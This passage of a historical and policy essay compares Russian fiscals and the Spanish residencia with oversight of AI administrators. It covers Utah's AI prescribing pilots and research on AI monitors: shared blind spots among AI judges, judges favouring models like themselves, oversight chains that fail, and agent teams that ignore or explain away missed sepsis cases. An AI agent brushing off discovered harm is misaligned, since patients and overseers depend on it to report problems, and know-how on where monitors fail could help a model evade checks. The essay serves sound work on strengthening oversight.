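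Peter also returned to Yavorsky's question about honest mistakes. The decree excused a procurator for an unintentional error in a report, since it was "better to err by reporting than by silence", but warned that he would be to blame if he erred often. A fiscal, by contrast, had to pay a fine for a single wholly false accusation, even if he had made it in good faith. Peter evidently worried more about procurators staying silent than about their making mistakes.

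The fiscals remained, but they now passed their reports to the procurators, who also watched them for misconduct. Historians disagree about what Peter intended. Pautov sets out the main positions in a dissertation on the fiscals, *Институт фискалов в России в первой трети XVIII в* (2007). N. V. Muravyov thought that Peter was replacing secret surveillance with a more stable institution. A. N. Filippov replied that the procurators could have achieved little alone, and that Peter wanted the fiscals to go on supplying them with cases. Peter created the post of general-fiscal a year later, which supports Filippov's view.

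The new layer soon had its own scandal. In the autumn of 1722, while Peter was away campaigning against Persia, the Senate discussed the postal service, which the senator Pyotr Shafirov ran. Grigory Skornyakov-Pisarev, Yaguzhinsky's deputy, told Shafirov to leave the room because he had an interest in the matter. Shafirov refused, and the two men traded insults and accusations. Skornyakov-Pisarev had a good legal point, but he was also an ally of Shafirov's enemy Menshikov.

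Only Peter could settle the dispute, and when he returned he had the High Court try the case. The court condemned Shafirov to death for several abuses, including obtaining extra pay for his brother. Peter commuted the sentence to exile when Shafirov's head was already on the block. Skornyakov-Pisarev, the procuracy's second-in-command, lost his rank and became a common soldier just over a year after the procuracy was created.

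### Where the layers led

Every layer caught criminals. The fiscals exposed senators and a governor, the Guards officers collected the evidence used to hang Gagarin, and the procuracy brought down the chief fiscal. But M. M. Bogoslovsky, another historian whom Pautov discusses, judged that the fiscals had uncovered many crimes and committed perhaps even more. He blamed their position as much as their characters, because a zealous fiscal clashed with powerful men who had connections throughout the government, and one who ignored crimes faced punishment from his superiors.

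Peter rarely learned of a monitor's dishonesty from the office he had placed above that monitor. Vasily Dolgorukov fell because of a quarrel in the royal family. The case against Nesterov started with a townsman's complaint about someone else, and Nesterov's bitterest accuser was a subordinate with a grudge. The procuracy deserves credit for tracing the townsman's complaint up to Nesterov, but it relied on someone outside the chain of monitors to make that complaint.

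Adding layers also created more places where a case could get lost. T. V. Barsov, another historian in Pautov's survey, noted that offices often passed the fiscals' cases to one another because none wanted to decide them. The Vlasov affair, which involved four chancelleries, fits that description. The state's auditors had the same trouble. Peter moved the audit of accounts from the Senate to an older chancellery and then to a new college, before returning it to the Senate in 1722 on the ground that the college and the Senate did the same work.

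Each dispute ended only when Peter took an interest in it. He had an owner's motive, because thefts from the treasury left him with fewer soldiers and ships, and he was unusually energetic. But he was often at war or abroad, could not read every denunciation with care, and was fond of Menshikov.

### After 1725

Peter died in January 1725. Within a month the Senate was dealing with Kosoi, who had begun to arrest Moscow merchants without authority and lock them up in a jail in his house. To extract confessions he made them wear iron collars of his own design, with long spikes and rattling rings at the ends, probably to keep them awake. On 22 February the Senate ordered the merchants' release and a search of the house. In 1727 it sentenced Kosoi to exile in Siberia for life and forbade the governor there to accept any denunciations from him. Serov thinks the scandal helped bring about the abolition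 of the fiscals in 1729.

The procuracy lost its power sooner. In February 1726 Peter's widow and successor, Catherine I, set up a Supreme Privy Council of leading nobles, dominated by Menshikov. It stood above the Senate, so a procurator-general who sat in the Senate could no longer watch the people who made the main decisions. Yaguzhinsky did not get a seat on the Council. That summer the government sent him to Poland as an envoy and appointed no one to replace him.

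The decree of 1722 became useless under Catherine without being repealed. The procurator-general's authority depended on his right to report to a ruler who would act on what he said, and Catherine left most business to the men he would have reported on. Empress Anna revived the post in 1730 and gave it back to Yaguzhinsky, but in 1731 she sent him to Berlin and came to rely on a small cabinet of ministers. Empress Elizabeth restored the procuracy more fully after she took power in 1741.

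The office then lasted until the monarchy ended in 1917, but the procurators-general took on the work they were supposed to supervise, as the Han inspectors had when they became governors. Under Catherine II, Prince Aleksandr Vyazemsky, procurator-general from 1764 to 1792, also ran the state's finances and much of its domestic administration.

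## Complaints from the governed: the Spanish residencia

The inquiry that destroyed Peter's chief fiscal began with a townsman's complaint about someone else. Spain made such complaints a routine part of government through the residencia. When an official's term ended, a judge invited the people he had governed to say what he had done to them. They already knew who had demanded a bribe or seized a field, so the crown did not need an inspector to find out.

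This review was called the residencia because the official had to reside in the place he had governed until it was over. Heredia López (2022), in *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen*, surveys the research on it and traces its roots to late Roman law. A thirteenth-century Castilian law code required outgoing judges to provide guarantors and remain for 50 days to answer complaints. Ferdinand and Isabella gave the procedure its lasting form in 1500, and it reached the Americas a year later. In Castile it applied mainly to town governors and their staff, but in America even viceroys had to undergo it.

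### From the edict to the appeal

Jiménez Pelayo (2009), in *Funcionarios ante la justicia*, studied 22 residencias of district magistrates in western Mexico between 1709 and 1790. These men governed their districts and judged lawsuits there. The authority that had appointed an official generally chose the judge for his residencia. For royal appointees, this was the Council of the Indies, which oversaw the American territories from Spain.

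The judge began by having a crier read an edict in the main town and the surrounding settlements. A 1709 edict gave people of any rank 30 days to bring a civil or criminal claim, and promised that nobody would harass them for it.

He then held a secret inquiry. He usually called 12 to 24 witnesses and asked each 15 to 28 set questions about matters such as bribes, excessive fees and the forced sale of goods to Indians. He also went through the official's papers, which filled 54 bundles in one mining town, and asked the treasury whether the official owed it money. The official could object to witnesses who were his enemies. When Cosme de Mier, the magistrate of La Barca, objected, the judge dismissed the original witnesses and examined 24 others. Many of those he dismissed were already pursuing a case against Mier in a higher court. Dismissing them protected Mier from malice, but it may also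 have excluded the people with the most to report.

In the open part of the residencia, anyone could sue the official for harm he had done, and the judge heard the claim as an ordinary lawsuit. The judge then drew up charges, heard the defence and gave a sentence. The audiencia at Guadalajara, a high court that also took part in government, made the final decision in these magistrates' cases. Viceroys appealed to the Council of the Indies. The official's bond or his guarantors covered any fines and costs he failed to pay, and his heirs could be liable if he had died.

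The law allowed 60 days for a residencia, with two more months if people brought claims, though the judges in the cases Jiménez Pelayo studied had orders to finish in 30 days. One residencia in 1732 took about that long. In another, the representative of the magistrate Manuel Baamonde received the charges in June 1786, but the case was still open in 1793. In 1807, a clerk was trying to collect his fees from Baamonde's guarantor.

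The crown also used the visita, an inspection of officials still in office that often covered a whole institution. It suited high court judges and others who might serve indefinitely, since a review at the end of their term could come decades too late. A visita could stop an abuse while it was going on, but witnesses had to testify against a man who still had power over them, whereas an official facing a residencia had at least given up his post.

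### A judge who expects to be judged

The residencia judge was often the official's successor. Castile made this the rule in 1648. The laws for the Americas forbade successors from judging district magistrates unless they were exceptionally suitable, but Jiménez Pelayo found successors acting as judges in six of her 22 cases. A successor had to travel to the district anyway, and he had good reason to find out what state it was in.

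He also knew that he would face a residencia himself in a few years. Heredia López notes that historians often explain lenient sentences this way. But the successor's own judge would not be the man he had spared, so leniency would help him only if officials shared a custom of going easy on one another and punished those who broke it.

Viceroys seem to have counted on that custom. *Los difusos límites de la corrupción* (Villareal Brasca, 2021) reports that they commonly asked the king to excuse them from the residencia, or at least to let their successors conduct it. The Prince of Esquilache, viceroy of Peru from 1615 to 1621, judged his predecessor, the Marquis of Montesclaros. According to *Controlar sin reformar* (Andújar Castillo, 2019), Esquilache concentrated on Montesclaros's secretary and declared the marquis himself a good servant of the king. Andújar Castillo suspects that the inquiry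 mainly taught Esquilache how a viceroy could make money.

A successor could also use the residencia against a rival. The historian Tamar Herzog found that the practice caused serious tension between incoming and outgoing magistrates around Quito. A successor could instead sell an acquittal. In about 1686, the Venetian ambassador Sebastiano Foscarini wrote that viceroys used their wealth to buy witnesses, judges and even the king's connivance.

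Sending an outsider avoided some of these problems, but he earned a daily fee at the official's expense. In one case the viceroy chose an army lieutenant from Toluca at seven pesos a day, which came to 210 pesos for 30 days' work and 420 for 60. The widow of the official under review asked for a local judge to save money, but the authorities refused. Castilian jurists blamed delays on judges and clerks who wanted to keep collecting fees.

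An official could appeal against a judge who was too harsh. People the official had injured had a motive to challenge a lenient judge, but they would have had to do it in a distant city. The crown's attorney in Guadalajara sometimes objected. After one judge praised the magistrate Vicente López Pintado, the attorney pointed out that nobody had reviewed the town council or examined the town's accounts. The audiencia confirmed the acquittal anyway and charged López Pintado ten pesos for each deputy who had failed to appear before it.

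### The judge who charged Esquilache 150 times

Esquilache had hoped for a judge like himself. But his patron, the Duke of Lerma, had fallen from power, and in 1620 the crown chose Antonio Fernández de Montiel, a lawyer from Granada. Montiel was to conduct the residencia in Lima and then join the audiencia of Charcas, in what is now Bolivia.

The inquiry opened in October 1621. When some of the public notices disappeared, Montiel offered 500 pesos for the culprits' names. Nobody came forward, and he wrote to the Council of the Indies that this silence proved how much people feared Esquilache. The viceroy's lawyer replied that missing notices only prolonged a process his client wanted to end.

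Montiel asked for a copy of every royal order that had reached Lima in six years, and hired many clerks and lawyers. He brought 150 charges against Esquilache, while no other Peruvian viceroy of the century faced more than 38. Many of the charges came from splitting one complaint into several. For example, Montiel divided a complaint about Esquilache's manners into separate charges for being slow to grant audiences, being cold and losing his temper.

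Montiel imposed penalties of 616,322 pesos, plus costs of 23,541. In January 1626 the Council threw out 93 of the charges and reduced the penalties to 80,000 pesos. But it could not cancel the costs, because Montiel's helpers had already done the work. The costs, under 4% of the original penalties, now equalled nearly 30% of the reduced ones. Villareal Brasca thinks Montiel probably took a share of the fees. The evidence is circumstantial, but such a share would explain both the length of the inquiry and the size of the penalties.

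In the same year the king reprimanded Montiel for showing "more passion than zeal" and fined him 3,000 ducats. Montiel appealed to the audiencia of Charcas, where he was now a judge, and his colleagues suspended collection of the fine. In response, the Council ordered officials to withhold his salary until he paid and fined the colleagues who had accepted his appeal.

The crown was eventually able to punish Montiel, a dishonest residencia judge, because Esquilache, the man he had wronged, was a rich nobleman who contested him at every stage and could take the case to Madrid. A villager whose complaint a judge had suppressed did not have the means to do this. Esquilache was not innocent either, since the Council upheld 57 charges against him. If Montiel had sold him an acquittal instead, both men would have had good reason to keep the deal secret.

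### What the acquittals can show

Historians disagree about how well the residencia worked, partly because its records are an uncertain guide to how officials behaved. Writers who relied on Esquilache's residencia have tended to portray him as merely lazy and corrupt. John Leddy Phelan drew on other sources for his 1967 history of Quito and credited Esquilache with successful negotiations there. Villareal Brasca points out that the residencia had left such achievements out.

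Herzog questioned whether catching offenders was the real purpose. She examined the residencias of 25 district magistrates and 12 members of the audiencia in the province of Quito between 1650 and 1750. The judges picked about 30 witnesses for a magistrate's review, nearly all from the local elite. Members of the audiencia were usually judged by their colleagues, and Indians in the countryside took no part in those inquiries. Private complaints were rare. Herzog concluded that the residencia was a ritual that displayed the king's authority and helped keep the peace by presenting the community as free of conflict.

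Larger samples also contain many acquittals. José Ignacio Fortea Pérez studied 1,394 residencias of Castilian town governors between 1558 and 1658, and found that the great majority passed. Jiménez Pelayo found the final sentence in 17 of her 22 cases. The audiencia acquitted 15 of these magistrates, including 12 against whom the judge had brought charges. One of the 12, Juan Flores, had faced 21 charges.

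Most of the charges were fairly minor, such as allowing gambling or failing to prevent fires in the fields. In 11 districts somebody had not paid the tax due on an appointment, which an official could usually settle by paying. The two men the audiencia convicted had both failed to hand over tribute that belonged to the crown. Two cases prove little, but they fit a pattern in which the crown pursued its own losses more seriously than those of its subjects.

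Governors of Nueva Vizcaya, in northern Mexico, did worse. Guillermo Porras Muñoz found 26 final sentences from the Council on governors and their deputies. The Council cleared three men of all blame, acquitted 12 more, barred two from judicial office for two years and fined the rest.

A high rate of acquittal could mean that fear of the residencia kept officials honest, or that judges overlooked officials' misconduct. Other records make the second explanation more likely for some viceroys. The Marquis of Castelfuerte, who governed Peru from 1724 to 1736, passed his residencia with a reputation for integrity, and the Council confirmed the verdict at least twice. The historian Alfredo Moreno Cebrián later traced how Castelfuerte had accumulated and laundered a fortune. In Mexico, the judge cleared the Count of Galve, viceroy from 1688 to 1696, after rejecting serious complaints for errors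 of form. Yet people at court knew that Galve had come home immensely rich.

Heredia López warns against judging the whole institution by its sentences. Some officials lost their posts, a few lost their lives, and complainants had a lawful outlet for their anger whatever the judge decided. He also cites María Ángeles Martín Romera, who found that ordinary people in Castile took an active part in residencias and helped shape the procedure. The evidence that the residencia failed is strongest for viceroys, because historians can check their wealth against other documents. For district magistrates, historians often have little evidence beyond the residencia itself.

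### The risk of complaining

Suppose a magistrate has taken land worth 100 pesos from a farmer, who has a one-in-five chance of proving it. A complaint is worth 20 pesos to the farmer on average, or 10 if a scribe and a journey cost him 10. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the magistrate's friends will retaliate and cost him 150, his expected loss of 15 exceeds that gain, and he does better to say nothing. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, members of the Cortes, Castile's parliament, complained that fear or friendship kept residents from testifying against their governors, and that the secret inquiry encouraged slander.

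Villagers could share the expense by complaining together, and several of the complaints in Jiménez Pelayo's cases came from whole communities. In the 1780s the Indians of San Martín de Copala accused their magistrate, Matías de Villalvazo, who owned a neighbouring estate, of invading their land, cutting off their water and stealing their agaves. They also said that his servants tied people up and took them away to be whipped. The sentence nevertheless called him a good official who deserved further posts, and disregarded the accusations because the villagers had not proved them within the time limit. They were still fighting his heirs over the land in the early nineteenth century.

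The Indians of Tequila accused their magistrate, Francisco Cárdenas, of seizing all their property and keeping their title deeds. The judge's legal adviser thought the proof too weak and left the decision to the audiencia. After the case moved to Guadalajara, the villagers withdrew it. Nobody recorded why, but Cárdenas soon returned to govern Tequila under a new title. This put anyone who had testified against him back under his authority, despite the edict's promise of protection.

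Language and social rank also affected what a judge heard. Indian witnesses were fewer than Spaniards and usually testified after them, and Jiménez Pelayo found no witnesses of mixed descent. At La Barca only one Indian witness spoke in Spanish, so the rest depended on an interpreter the judge had chosen. Powerful residents had no such difficulty, and in the eighteenth century the Council of the Indies complained that they used residencias to take revenge on conscientious junior officials. Penalties for false complaints could deter such people but also frighten honest complainants. When a man in Mexico City lost a suit against a member of the audiencia, the court fined him for false evidence, expressly to discourage others.

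### The last decision stayed with the crown

The people of Tequila could describe what Cárdenas had done, but unlike Hurwicz's voters, who could remove a corrupt supervisor, they had no say in whether he came back. Their evidence made the judge less dependent on other officials, but the king and his councils still decided what to do with it, so the residencia, like the censor's memorial, ultimately depended on the ruler.

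The crown often used this power to soften sentences. The Count of Baños, viceroy of Mexico from 1660 to 1664, faced 178 charges and a penalty of about 400,000 pesos, which the Council cut to less than 30,000. He went on to serve in the royal household and rose to the highest rank of the nobility. *Interpreting Corruption* recounts that the Marquis of Villarrocha, captain general of Panama, lost three corruption cases at first instance but was eventually acquitted on every charge. Some of these reductions may have corrected excesses like Montiel's. But Francisco de Seijas y Lobera, a hostile critic writing around 1702, claimed that viceroys paid protectors on the Council before they sailed, and that when they came home they were asked only how much they had brought back to share, not how they had governed.

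A ruler could also postpone the review. In May 1680 Spain's chief minister, the Duke of Medinaceli, had his brother appointed viceroy of Mexico for three years. On the same day the brother received a secret order extending his term by three more years. Andújar Castillo notes that this let him begin a second term without a residencia for the first.

By then the crown was selling offices to raise money. From the 1670s it sold district governorships directly from Madrid, and buyers wanted to recover what they had paid. It later sold seats on the audiencias too, so some of the judges who oversaw the governors had also bought their posts.

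In *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, on the JOP blog, the political scientist Jenny Guardado describes her 2022 study of how these sales affected eighteenth-century Peru. She used the price of a governorship to measure what buyers expected to make from it, mostly by illegal means. Because the crown's finances or the state of the economy might have affected both prices and the membership of the audiencia, she looked at changes that followed the deaths of audiencia members, which altered the mix of judges at times unrelated to the sale of governorships.

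Governorships' prices rose faster when men who had bought their seats dominated the audiencia. The effect was larger in provinces where governors were known to make good profits from taxes, mining or forced sales. Guardado's explanation is that judges colluded with governors, going into business with them and then hearing the complaints against them. The study covers oversight in general rather than residencias alone, and prices reflect what buyers expected to gain rather than what they stole. But Guardado also found that uprisings were much more likely when purchasers controlled the court and people who could not dismiss a governor had little hope of a fair hearing.

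## Layered oversight of automated administrators

Most of these empires' remedies for dishonest officials and inspectors relied on what people want and fear. Some governments now let software make decisions that used to require an official or a licensed professional. An automated administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out administrative decisions for a public authority, or under its licence. It has no use for bribes, but it can make mistakes, and so can whoever checks it.

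### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians check the system in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

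The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the state's own account, which is partly different. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only when physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stop". A hard stop is a rule that makes the system refuse a case or pass it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. Reviews then become weekly, and are later reduced to a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

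Both versions relax the checking as evidence builds up, but rare errors take a long time to appear. If the system prescribed something harmful to one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients. At one in 500, the chance would be 82%. If the system later issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, two of them harmful, and physicians examined a random tenth, they would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones. Utah limits the damage by letting the system choose only from a short list of low-risk creams and gels.

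A fuller chain of oversight has four links. The automated administrator makes a decision, a second AI system (the AI monitor) checks it, a human reviewer looks at some or all of the results, and a regulator or court provides a further check. In Utah, fixed rules do much of what an AI monitor might do elsewhere. Physicians provide the next check, followed by two state offices and finally the courts, where patients can still sue for malpractice.

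The links in the chain of oversight are not fully separate, because Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical advisor. This is not evidence that he would approve a bad prescription, but it is a conflict of interest similar to the one in Gujarat, where polluting factories paid the people who measured their emissions until an experiment changed the arrangement.

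### What the regulator gets to read

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, shows how much a regulator can depend on the firm it regulates. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. About three months after it went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received two monthly reports from the company and knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also sent its own analyses of cases where physicians disagreed with the system, and rated the risk in all of them between none and "minor-to-moderate".

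The regulator was reading a summary written by the party with the most to gain from a good one, though those ratings may well have been fair. The superiors of Qing magistrates were in the same position when they read the monthly register of lawsuits. Outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. The office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

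The State of Utah later asked for third-party validation of the reported data, which its slides for the state medical board list among the improvements to the pilot. According to the state's published answers on its pilots, outside technical firms and academic health organisations also review de-identified decision logs to verify developers' claims.

A raw log is better evidence than a summary because the software writes an entry for every case, before anyone knows which cases will look bad. To hide a case, a company would have to alter its logging software or delete entries, and either act can leave traces. The log is most useful when it is sent directly to the regulator and records what the patient submitted, what the system decided and when. A log that holds only the system's written explanation of each decision is another summary by the party under inspection.

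No regulator can read the millions of entries in a complete log, so it has to sample them or use an AI monitor to pick out the suspicious ones. If it uses a monitor, it depends on that monitor's choices. The log also can't show that a patient sent in an old photograph or forgot to mention a drug. Doctronic's pilot and Nolla's both let the patient ask for a human physician, who can ask questions the form left out.

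### Albania's virtual minister

The people who run an automated administrator can be a greater danger than the software. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would keep corruption out of public tenders. Within a year, prosecutors had opened a major investigation into the state agency that developed Diella, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which relays findings by the OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists. 24 ore's *OCCRP* reports that the investigation concerns rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. Sula's polemical article *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

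Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations, which concern the agency's tenders and not any tampering with Diella. But the case suggests that overseers should look beyond the software. An official can steer a contract to a friend without corrupting the software that compares the bids, either by writing specifications that only one firm meets or by deciding which bids reach the software. Mingzhu allegedly had the same kind of control over censors' memorials.

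### Panels of monitors with the same blind spots

Having several other AI systems examine each decision an automated administrator makes helps little if those systems share the same mistakes, just as adding inspectors helps little if they all rely on the same clerk. It is still the obvious way to check the administrator, because adding AI monitors costs little money. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Developers now often have these models grade one another's work.

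Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a fair way to measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will usually agree just because both are usually right. An older measure therefore removes the agreement that chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

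If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement and also accounts for each model's confidence.

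Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate judges tend to resemble accurate candidates. But the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a larger model from another company. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

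A monitor that makes the same mistake as the system it checks will accept that mistake as correct. The two need no bargain for this to happen, so it isn't collusion. Remedies for collusion, such as Kofman and Lawarrée's rewards, don't help because the monitor cannot detect the problem.

Better models may not solve this either. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among those that shared a developer or a basic design.

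More recent work has estimated what a panel of such judges is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. Adding more judges of the same sort would achieve little, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. At this correlation, a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6.

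In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges did somewhat better and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. A regulator who treated their unanimous verdict as ten separate opinions would still be far too confident.

A majority vote can be worse than a single good judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way of telling which one.

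These figures come from tests with known answers, and most of the models are older or weaker than the best now in use. They still suggest that a regulator should pay for a different kind of check before buying another AI monitor. For a prescription, that could be a fixed rule against combining certain drugs, or a pharmacist who talks to the patient. Either can fail, but for reasons that have little to do with a language model's training.

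### Teams in which nobody checks

An organisation can also lose a check by dividing up the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal.

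The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which already brought the average cost to $1,445.

Each team had eight programmers and a manager that split the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for the next two models, but only 1 and 5 for the other two. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos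 Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and notice the missed patients. When they did notice, they less often fixed the problem and more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Three facts about each run (whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it) statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where these facts consistently mattered for only one model.

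Peer review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but did not help consistently. The researchers got the best results when they named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

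The six superiors of a Qing magistrate were in much the same position as the reviewers, since each could suppose that one of the other five would notice a missing lawsuit. Making one person responsible removes that excuse, but it also makes that person the last check inside the team. In the experiment, the safety lead ran on the same model as everyone else. Naming a lead can therefore get someone to look for problems, but it can't fix a blind spot that the whole team shares. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a choice between safety and cost, so ordinary office work may produce smaller gaps.

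### Weaker overseers for stronger systems

A monitor may also be less capable than the system it checks. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In one proposal, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats each step of oversight as a contest between overseer and overseen, and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding intermediate systems can make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding against a much stronger system. With one intermediate system, each of the two steps might succeed 75% of the time, so both would succeed 56% of the time. With four steps at 85% each, the overall chance would fall to 52%.

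"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the best achievable success rates for chains of overseers in four games, when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, and less often when the final system was stronger still. These results come from games and can't be read as forecasts for any public service, but they show that success depends heavily on the task and that a long chain can fail even if no link is dishonest.

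Evidence from training is more encouraging. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models, some of them wrong, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the small supervisors' 79.2%. They gained most where their mistakes had differed most from their supervisors' mistakes. A weak overseer can evidently be useful if it has information that the stronger system lacks. However, these models were very small by current standards, and the benefit may shrink if capable models' errors continue to become more similar.

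### A new monitor with the same training

Imperial states rotated inspectors to give them little time to strike bargains with the officials they inspected, and to let their successors expose what they had hidden. An AI monitor can serve for a much shorter time, because its operator can make it start each case with no memory of the last one. This leaves no relationship to exploit, but the monitor will also miss any fraud that is visible only across many cases.

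The second purpose of rotation is harder to achieve. Replacing one copy of a model with another changes nothing, because both copies will make the same kinds of mistake. A newer version from the same company may share much of its predecessor's training. Even a change of supplier may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors. In one dataset, however, judges from the same family resembled each other more than judges from different families did, so a different supplier is still worth having.

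Suppose a monitor has let through 100 bad decisions, and its successor would normally catch 90% of such decisions. The successor will find about 90 of them if the two monitors share no blind spots, but only about 45 if a shared blind spot caused half of the misses. It still has a great advantage over a Ming inspector, because it can re-examine every decision in the log exactly as its predecessor saw it.

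### Tests, punishments and liability

Many of the incentives that kept human inspectors honest, such as the hope of a governorship or concern for their children's inheritance, would not apply to software. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that performs badly, and this changes how the next version behaves. That corrects faults after they appear, but there is no good reason to assume that the prospect of retraining or withdrawal deters a model from carelessness as the threat of exile might deter a censor.

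Planted tests, such as those in Rahman's contract, carry over much better, since they measure what a monitor catches without relying on its motives. They are also far easier to run on software. A regulator could mix 300 prescriptions with known errors into an AI monitor's work in an afternoon. If the monitor caught them all, the regulator could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The result would reveal little about errors the test's designers did not think of. The planted cases also have to look like real ones, and the regulator should write new ones regularly so that nobody can train a monitor on the answers.

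People and companies further up the chain can still be punished. In Utah each AI prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. Patients keep the right to sue for malpractice, and the company may not use its terms and conditions to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Before enrolling anyone, it must insure itself against the AI's errors or show that it can cover their cost. The state can end a pilot at any time.

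These rules give the company an owner's interest in accuracy, since a single $50,000 judgment would wipe out more than 10,000 monthly fees of $4.99. The rules are harder on the physician. Once the pilot reaches the sampling stage, a doctor who looks at one prescription in ten is still the prescriber of record for the other nine. That is fair only if the doctor, not the company, can decide to enlarge the sample or stop the system.

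Some legal duties are also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Utah replies that its agreements concern only state rules and do not affect the agency's powers, which does not answer her question.

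### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Utah, like many governments, puts a human reviewer near the end of the chain, but people tend to defer to automated advice, a habit known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced, despite years of training, fell from about 82% to 45%.

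Deference also distorts the figures that regulators rely on. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and Utah requires at least 95% agreement before it relaxes the checks. A doctor who approved everything without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Regulators therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether the system is excellent or the reviewers are inattentive, and inattentive reviewers would help a pilot advance sooner.

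Early results from the Doctronic pilot use a better benchmark, which is how often clinicians agree with each other. According to the slides for the medical board, they agreed with the system just as often. But this comparison is sound only if the reviewers reached their own view before they saw the system's. A regulator could require this order for a random share of cases. It could also plant a few wrong recommendations among the real ones to test whether reviewers notice, and intercept them before they reached a pharmacy.

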